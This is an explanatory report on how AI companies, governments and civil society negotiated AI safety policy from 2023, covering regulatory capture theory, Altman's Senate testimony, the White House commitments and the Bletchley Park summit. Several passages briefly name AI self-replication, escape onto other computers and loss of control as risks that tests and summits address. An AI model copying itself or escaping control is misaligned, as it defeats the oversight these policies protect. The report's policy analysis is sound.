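# How AI companies, governments and civil society negotiate the AI safety agenda

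## The parties, the forums and the meaning of regulatory capture

AI safety policy consists of laws, public promises and testing arrangements meant to limit the harm AI systems could do. Since 2023 three parties have negotiated over it. Frontier AI companies, also called labs, develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments pass the laws and host most of the meetings. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as trade unions, rights groups, consumer bodies and campaign groups.

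AI companies, governments and civil society argue about which AI risks deserve attention and who should act on them. They also argue about the companies' role in writing the rules, because the firms that a safety rule would bind supply much of the knowledge needed to write it. Critics often call the result regulatory capture, but they use the phrase for opposite complaints. Some believe large companies want strict rules to shut out smaller rivals, while others believe the companies want no real rules at all.

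### What each party brings

A company brings to the negotiations its models, the people who built them and the records of how they were built. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see what went into its training or what the company found in its own tests unless the company tells them, so governments have to ask the company for this information. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence in the United States, gives the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names fast innovation, this gap in information and concentrated resources as the features that make an industry prone to capture. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own.

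Governments have the legal authority to tax, forbid and compel, which even the richest company lacks. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated this power to coerce as the state's one basic resource. Governments also control access to their markets, so a company that wants to sell in the European Union has to obey EU law wherever its offices are.

Civil society groups cannot compel a company or open up its models. They bring legitimacy, since they can claim to speak for people who would bear the harm, as well as expertise from outside the industry and publicity that can hurt a company that breaks a promise. Their position weakens when the discussion becomes technical. A British think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that a political question in which many groups have a stake can become a matter for technicians.

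Each of the three groups has internal disagreements. Some companies let anyone download the weights of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cannot recall a model afterwards. A rule that makes developers responsible for what users do with a model would hurt these companies more than it would hurt those that keep their models on their own servers. Companies also disagree about binding law. Some have publicly asked for it, though Wei and colleagues note that many of these are much less supportive in private. By contrast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced donations in 2023 to candidates who oppose "misguided regulatory policy".

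Civil society groups disagree about which harms matter most. Some work on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination or surveillance, and others on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control. The two compete for time at summits. Governments are also divided, between countries that want to host the industry and countries that mainly buy from it, and in the United States between the federal government and the states.

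### The forums from 2023 to 2026

The parties have met, or fought, in these places:

- July 2023: the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.
- May 2024: companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
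- February 2025: France hosted the next summit, in Paris.
- July 2025: the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- August 2025: the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.
- September 2025: California enacted a law on frontier models, and New York followed in December.
- February 2026: India hosted a summit in New Delhi.
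- September 2026: the US president and AI companies signed the White House Accord.

Much of this negotiation produced voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. The state laws are legally binding, and the European code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is also binding.

### Stigler's theory and the modern definition

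Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, contrary to the view that regulation exists to protect the public. His first example was American oil import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. The industry did not take the cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing refiners would have had to share it with them. From this Stigler drew the general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will use the state to control entry. His evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

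On this theory, a few producers with much at stake can organise, pay lobbyists and finance campaigns. Voters put up with such arrangements because millions of consumers each lose only a little and have little reason even to find out. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Stigler's article became the founding text on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it.

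Later economists widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed models of the revolving door, lobbying through information, and coercion. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes its very broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Under this definition, all successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying for a good law.

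Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition, adapted from Dal Bó, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and others, that is more useful for judging cases. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A critic therefore has to show a bad outcome, the industry's influence, and a mechanism that links them. Under this definition, a bad law that a government writes without any help from companies is an ordinary policy failure, and heavy lobbying that leaves the public no worse off is not capture. Some influence is welcome, since officials who never spoke to a developer would write worse rules.

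Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard for claims of capture. They ask for evidence that the industry intended to move policy away from the public interest and acted to do so. They also ask the critic for an account of the public interest clear enough to be proved wrong.

Carpenter and Moss argue that scholars and journalists diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the commission that supervised the railways to come to share their views. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it proves only that one interested man expected this to happen. Carpenter and Moss also object to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from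 its effects. Every rule makes somebody better off, so finding a beneficiary doesn't show that the rule was meant to benefit them.

Regulatory capture is hard to identify because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named fourteen goals for AI regulation, including harm prevention, innovation, privacy and national competitiveness. Even if they agree about who lobbied whom, someone who puts innovation first may call a licensing rule captured, while someone who puts harm prevention first may call it a success.

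Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce a regulation's benefits but still leave the public better off than it would be with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. The distinction matters because people who allege capture often immediately demand that the regulation be abolished, which weak capture does not justify.

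### Rules that are too heavy and rules that are too weak

Stigler's kind of capture produces a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that established companies can bear but newcomers cannot. People in the AI debate often call this barrier a moat. The opposite kind, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, leaves regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. Officials may write lax rules or neglect to enforce strict ones. They may also use preemption, a national law or order that overrides or blocks the laws of individual states.

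A banking case illustrates how preemption works and how hard capture is to prove. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, which she said broke California law. During the case, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule that late fees counted as "interest". Under that rule, only South Dakota's law applied to the fees. Citibank had based its card business there because the state's rules suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed the bank, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014) describes the case as part of a long campaign to free banks from state law, but he does not conclude that the agency was captured. One can argue in good faith that credit is cheaper when banks don't have to follow fifty sets of fee rules.

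Public accusations of capture in AI usually follow Stigler in claiming that the big labs want licences so that start-ups cannot compete. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues worried instead about weak rules or none. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts that the labs want to shut out competitors, because technology firms have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that an AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose incomes AI could threaten, such as lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies. These groups could also push a regulator to act against the public interest, by adopting rules that protect them from AI.

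Hypothetical figures help in assessing the claim about moats. If a safety rule cost every AI company $5 million a year for testing, paperwork and audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance. A company with $10 million in revenue would spend 50%, which would probably put it out of business. If the rule applied only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, the smaller company would be exempt.

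| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, threshold of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |

With a threshold, the heaviest possible burden is the fixed cost divided by the threshold, here 1%. This removes almost all of the largest company's advantage over smaller rivals, though it still pays the same amount. So the merit of a complaint that a safety law will crush start-ups depends on the law's threshold, which anyone can look up.

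A revenue threshold has its own problems. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $500 million suddenly owes the full $5 million. More seriously, the threshold would let an AI company with rich investors but hardly any revenue train a dangerous model outside the rule. Revenue is also the wrong measure of whether such a company can afford $5 million, which is 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. An economist at an American think tank made much the same point to Wei and colleagues, dismissing worries about regulatory barriers at that scale of spending.

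Politics does not always favour the largest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of regulated industries with many firms.

A real barrier to entry does not by itself prove regulatory capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two American examples, the safety and efficacy tests for new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both impose costs that large firms can bear far more easily than small ones, and the banking rules led many smaller banks to leave the business. But such rules may still do more good than harm, depending on how they affect drug safety and bank failures, which can't be judged by counting the surviving firms.

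### How influence reaches a decision

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies people discuss before anyone makes a decision. Companies can do it by running workshops for officials on which AI harms are important, or by warning that regulation would let China win the AI race. They can also publish safety frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they are found. Once a few companies have these frameworks, legislators can easily use them as the starting point for a draft law. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can be beneficial. But when a draft starts from the companies' choice of risks, everyone else has to argue for adding others.

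Companies can influence the same officials at a later stage by controlling the information that reaches them. A company can withhold its test results, answer questions slowly, or release only the examples that make it look good. An official may then reach a reasonable conclusion from facts the company selected.

Cultural capture can happen without bribes or secrecy. Kwak developed the idea to explain why American financial regulators sided with the banks so often before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when many of them seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. He describes three channels, which ProMarket summarises: regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people whose status they look up to, and people in their social circle. In AI policy, status probably matters most, since few officials have built a model and many want to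 meet people who have. Cultural capture is hard to prove because, from outside, a minister persuaded by a good argument looks the same as one dazzled by a famous founder. Carpenter and Moss therefore want the same evidence of intent and harm as for any other form of capture.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between government posts and industry jobs. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Wei and colleagues report both cases. Nothing in the Microsoft case shows that the hire secured the second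 seat. A strict ban on such moves would deprive governments of some of the few people who understand the technology.

Companies can influence officials indirectly, through people whom the officials trust. University researchers often need a company's money or computing power to study large models. A company can also fund a professorship for academics who already agree with it, or give them a place on an advisory board, without having to change anyone's opinion. Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events can have a similar effect in the media. The same worry applies to third-party evaluators, organisations outside both company and government that test models or audit safety controls, when they depend on the companies for work. These relationships count as capture only if the academics, journalists or auditors have in turn shifted policy against the public interest.

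### Four questions for each case

Most of this influence happens in private, so an outsider has to start with the public record of a negotiation. Four questions cover most of that record, and they apply equally to a summit, a drafting group and a state legislature.

1. Who set the agenda? The evidence is in the invitation, the first draft and the list of risks, and in what dropped out between one version and the next.
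2. Who was in the room? A guest list is a start, but a group that could speak in the plenary may have had no part in the drafting.
3. What did the parties promise, and in what words? "Will publish" and "intend to work towards" commit a company to very different things.
4. Who checks? It may be a regulator with the power to fine, a government institute that tests what the company lets it test, an evaluator in the company's pay, or nobody.

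## The 2023 calls for regulation by company leaders and the White House commitments

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking governments to regulate them. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, so the companies had an early chance to say which dangers mattered and what to do about them. In July the White House obtained written promises from seven of the companies.

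### Altman's proposal to the Senate

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology who had founded AI companies. No trade union, rights group or consumer body testified.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass tests before release, including one for whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would carry out audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman himself would be qualified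 to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Altman said the amount of computing power that goes into a model would be the easiest basis for deciding who needs a licence, but he preferred to test what the model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. He warned against requirements that OpenAI could meet but a smaller company could not, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. This proposal does not fit the theory that the labs wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, although an offer to spare small firms commits the labs to nothing until someone sets the threshold.

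The licensing proposal would also have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing to apply as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), not to what models could do at the time.

Witnesses and senators also discussed other remedies. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk is greatest. She opposed a new agency, though less firmly when Senator Cory Booker pressed her. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people who are harmed sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Hawley also raised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than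 GPT-4. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and again recommended audits and safety standards.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that a new agency would need money and scientific expertise. Without these, he told the witnesses, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

Congress had not created the agency by the time Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025. Fortune (2025) called that second appearance "worlds away" from the first. Altman now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

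### The extinction statement and the meetings with leaders

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers.

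The statement put extinction risk on the agenda without proposing a remedy, so people who disagreed about licences, pauses and lawsuits could all sign it. At the hearing two weeks earlier, Hawley had listed the harms that worried him: lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. His list did not include extinction. Altman had told the senators they were right to spend most of the session on current risks, but he asked them to make time for the risks of more capable systems too.

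The academic signatures count against the idea that companies invented the extinction risk for their own benefit. Hinton had left Google that month and Bengio worked at a university, and neither had an obvious way to profit from a licensing scheme. But company heads had much better access to the people who could act on the warning. Altman and other technology executives visited the White House in early May. On 24 May Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley Park summit that autumn. Altman also spent about a month touring world capitals, where he met heads of government and called for global regulation.

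### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union was already writing a binding law. Its draft AI Act would hold providers of "high-risk" systems to strict requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, written for TIME magazine, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission. The records included a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022.

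| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | European Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | No such default, and a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work | No such amendment |
| Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | An exemption close to the request |

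The duties for foundation models included preventing illegal content, disclosing the use of copyrighted training material and assessing risks. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category. Perrigo called Parliament's version the final text, but Parliament still had to negotiate with the member governments. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 kept general-purpose models in a separate category.

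"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, after reading the white paper. The table supports her claim, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's request caused the result. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, and a legislator could have reached the same view without any of them. The documents record what OpenAI wanted and when it asked, but proving causation would require evidence from officials or legislators, such as a note citing the white paper as the reason for a change. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments and that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then.

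A claim of capture would also require harm to the public, which is disputable here. A blanket high-risk label would have brought every general-purpose system under strict duties, whatever people used it for. Microsoft and Google argued that those duties belonged with the companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. Although that would have suited them, it isn't an absurd way to divide responsibility.

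Perrigo contrasted OpenAI's public calls for guardrails with its private lobbying. Part of that contrast comes from timing, since the white paper preceded both ChatGPT and the Senate hearing. The two positions are also compatible, because a company can want licences for future models and light rules for present ones. A public remark by Altman is more awkward for OpenAI. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

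### Sincere or self-serving

Some who heard Altman's warnings believed he meant them. Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". Altman testified that he held no equity in OpenAI. Blumenthal had met many industries that favour rules in general while opposing every specific one, but he sensed a willingness here that was "genuine and authentic".

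Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described the same testimony as a charm offensive aimed at light-handed legislation. Chander thought OpenAI used talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Marcus also warned at the hearing that regulation might become a show that only "keep[s] out the little players".

These judgements are compatible, because an executive can fear the systems he expects to build and still want light rules for the ones he sells. A company's response to a specific binding rule is better evidence of its position than its chief executive's statements about regulation. Daniel Leufer of the rights group Access Now made this point about the white paper. He said OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but refused when they proposed making those measures the legal minimum. On the evidence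 of 2023, OpenAI was most enthusiastic about regulation when no rules had been drafted.

### The White House commitments, clause by clause

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* named the seven companies that President Biden had invited: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023, the White House announced a second group in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Apple joined in July 2024.

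*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), released in July 2023, contains eight commitments, but its scope clause greatly narrows them. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. These commitments therefore did not apply to any product then on sale. Read literally, they would never apply to a company that caught up with the leaders without overtaking them. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew attention to the clause within days. For the companies that signed in September, the White House closed this gap by using each company's own most advanced model as the threshold.

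The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The areas include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. The list covers concerns from both sides of the argument over present and future harms. However, the commitments don't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release, so a company could find a dangerous capability and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

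In the White House commitments, the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments. Their one firm commitment on information sharing was to establish or join a forum that "can facilitate" it.

The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it, running a programme to detect insider threats and storing the weights securely. This is among the most concrete promises, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its weights for anyone to download. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws.

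The companies agreed to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, along with tools to detect content from their own systems. The commitment does not cover text, or systems released before the company has its watermark ready, and it sets no deadline for having one.

The remaining commitments concern public reports, research on societal risks, and AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The introduction gives companies a duty to make their test results public, but the commitment itself requires them to publish results on dangerous capabilities only as far as they can do so responsibly. That exception is sensible for instructions for making a pathogen, but the company decides when it applies.

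*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that some of the commitments involved outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding law, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

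### The Frontier Model Forum

In the same month as the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, which fulfilled their promise to establish or join such a forum. Campus Technology (2023) reported that, at its founding, the Forum invited organisations to join if they developed and deployed frontier models, were dedicated to safety and were willing to share research. Universities and campaign groups could not meet the first of these conditions. The Forum also planned an advisory board.

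Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members. A year later, its *Membership* page still listed only those six, without xAI. The Forum finances safety research through a fund and publishes technical reports, some of them on the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in 2024. It has also become active in Washington, and lists testimony to a House subcommittee on AI security in June 2026.

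In March 2025, twenty months after the Frontier Model Forum was founded, its members signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum says its mandate is to be a channel between industry, civil society and government, but only the member firms are parties to this agreement.

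### How well the companies kept their promises

A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done. All but Inflection answered. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two authors independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

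| Signed | Companies | Mean score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | OpenAI, 83.3% | Inflection, 36.7% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | IBM, 53.3% | Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI among those on 36.7% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | Apple | Apple |

The average company scored 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership earned most of the six a point for sharing information about risks, but that indicator adds only 3.3 percentage points to a score, so it explains little of the gap.

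The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next-lowest score, at 34.4%, which is surprising because these schemes need publicity to attract reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only companies to show red-teaming in every risk area on the list.

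Watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, but many companies earned their points by not making audio or image models. Among the eight that made them, the average was 83.9%.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

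The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, all sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which a company would do anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report after six months on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it regardless.

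## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023: who was invited and which risks were discussed

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak had announced it in June, soon after the statement on extinction risk. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). As recently as March, his government's white paper on AI regulation had given existential risk only a few words.

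### How the government chose the subject

The introductory paper in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series set out two main risks of "frontier AI" for the summit to discuss. These were misuse, for example to plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to domestic policy.

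A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for it, explained the focus on frontier AI to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to the hearing transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he cited a rumoured cost of $60 million for training GPT-4 and expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. He argued that higher spending tends to produce more capable models, but that even the developers couldn't predict which abilities would appear. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also justified the focus by saying that no international body had worked in depth on the frontier alone. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch replied in *AI Safety Summit* that many well-resourced organisations, often with links to technology companies, were already studying catastrophic risks.

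The word "frontier" came from the AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traced it to a paper that OpenAI published in July 2023 and to the Frontier Model Forum, which started later that month. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the term a moving target that exempts existing models from regulation. His criticism fits the Forum's definition, which covered only models that "exceed" the best existing ones. The British government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" them, which brought GPT-4 within the summit's scope. But a model drops out of the British definition once newer ones overtake it, even if many people still use it.

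Several of the government's advisers had ties to the industry. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in people who start technology companies. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by a campaign group hostile to the organisers, lists two co-founders of Google's DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, among Entrepreneur First's investors. Paul Christiano, a member of the government's AI taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Byline Times (2023) asked the technology department whether he still had a financial interest in the company and got no answer.

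The taskforce's advisory board also included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Both could see without a company's help that AI might help someone build a weapon. The business ties are a reason for disclosure, but they don't show that anyone chose the subject for commercial reasons.

### The guest list

In early October Clifford announced a meeting of about 100 people, divided roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), he said he was keeping it small because Bletchley Park has little space and he wanted a focused discussion. In the end about 150 people came. The UK government published the names of the invited organisations the day before the summit.

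| Category | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND, Stanford University |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, techUK |
| Governments other than Britain's | 27 | China, Kenya, United States |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO |

Academia and civil society form the largest group, with 46 of the 120 names, but the category is very broad. At least 17 of the 46 are universities or parts of universities. Others include a British government research agency that Clifford chaired, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The list includes no trade unions or consumer bodies. Of the 40 industry organisations, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

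Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* gave a very different impression of the balance of participants, describing Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, as one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table". It also reported complaints from medium-sized technology companies that only companies with the largest models could get an invitation.

Both reports fit the second day better than the first. On the first day, the guests sat in parallel roundtables, and the companies on the list included the chip designer Arm, the defence firm Helsing and small developers such as Conjecture, none of which had one of the largest models. The second day had its own invitation list, with nine developers. Kak addressed heads of government and company executives that day, so the figure of three probably refers to the smaller meeting. The companies discussed government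 testing at that meeting, and the full guest list does not show how few outsiders were present.

Clifford defended the choice of companies in a thread reported by Tech Monitor. He argued that a summit about the most powerful models should invite the companies that build them, and that scrutiny of those companies would leave companies with a narrower focus free to innovate. He denied that this would let the large companies "pull up the drawbridge". Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capital investor, objected that start-ups would be left out of decisions about them.

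The UK government held or joined 24 events before the summit, with partners such as the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. According to the government, some participants warned of regulatory capture, by which they meant that complicated rules would favour large and often foreign companies. The events let more people give their views, but those who attended only these events had no say in the texts at Bletchley.

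### What the governments and companies agreed

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included China and the United States. New Zealand attended but did not join until October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also called the issues of fairness, bias, privacy and human rights "critically important". The signatories resolved to cooperate on identifying and understanding frontier risks, and to act on them "as appropriate". They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

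None of this required countries to pass laws or companies to run tests. The countries did not decide how much risk was too much, or who would judge whether action had become appropriate. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty. He still considered the shared statement on what frontier AI is an achievement, because the question had been contentious beforehand.

The understanding on testing is a separate text with far fewer parties, though Axios conflated the two texts and reported that 27 governments had agreed to test models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and nine companies as parties. Seven of the companies had made the original White House commitments in July. The British organisers added xAI and Mistral, a French developer that releases open models.

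China was not part of the testing agreement. While Sunak met what officials called "like-minded" countries, China's minister attended a parallel session that Donelan chaired. Clifford said this had been the plan from the start, because Chinese and Western AI companies don't serve each other's markets and the tests involve national security.

The parties "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The text doesn't list the models, set a date, specify terms of access or require a company to delay a model that fails.

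The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) made the agreement sound firmer, saying that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" before release. But when Dawn Butler, an MP, asked whether the companies had to give access, Clifford answered that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Before the summit, three labs had promised the British taskforce access to their models. The summit raised the number to nine and brought in other governments, a real but modest gain. Axios reported that even Kak, who warned in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023) against entrenching the dominance of a few companies, praised the promise of testing before release.

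Some participants also wanted stricter measures, such as turning the voluntary commitments into law or requiring proof that a model is safe before its release. Others suggested that governments test models during training. The chair's summary lists these as ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France. The countries did agree to commission a scientific report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

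### Two protests with different demands

Critics of the summit made two protests. One was an open letter to Sunak, which more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The Trades Union Congress, the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists the American and European union federations, Amnesty International and Privacy International among the signatories. Most of the signatories were not invited to the summit.

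They complained mainly that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies that built the systems sought to shape the rules. Their examples were all present harms, such as an algorithm firing a worker or a loan decision based on a postcode. They asked for an "equal seat at the table". Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data set out their case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The three coordinating groups also took part in an alternative forum in London the day before the summit.

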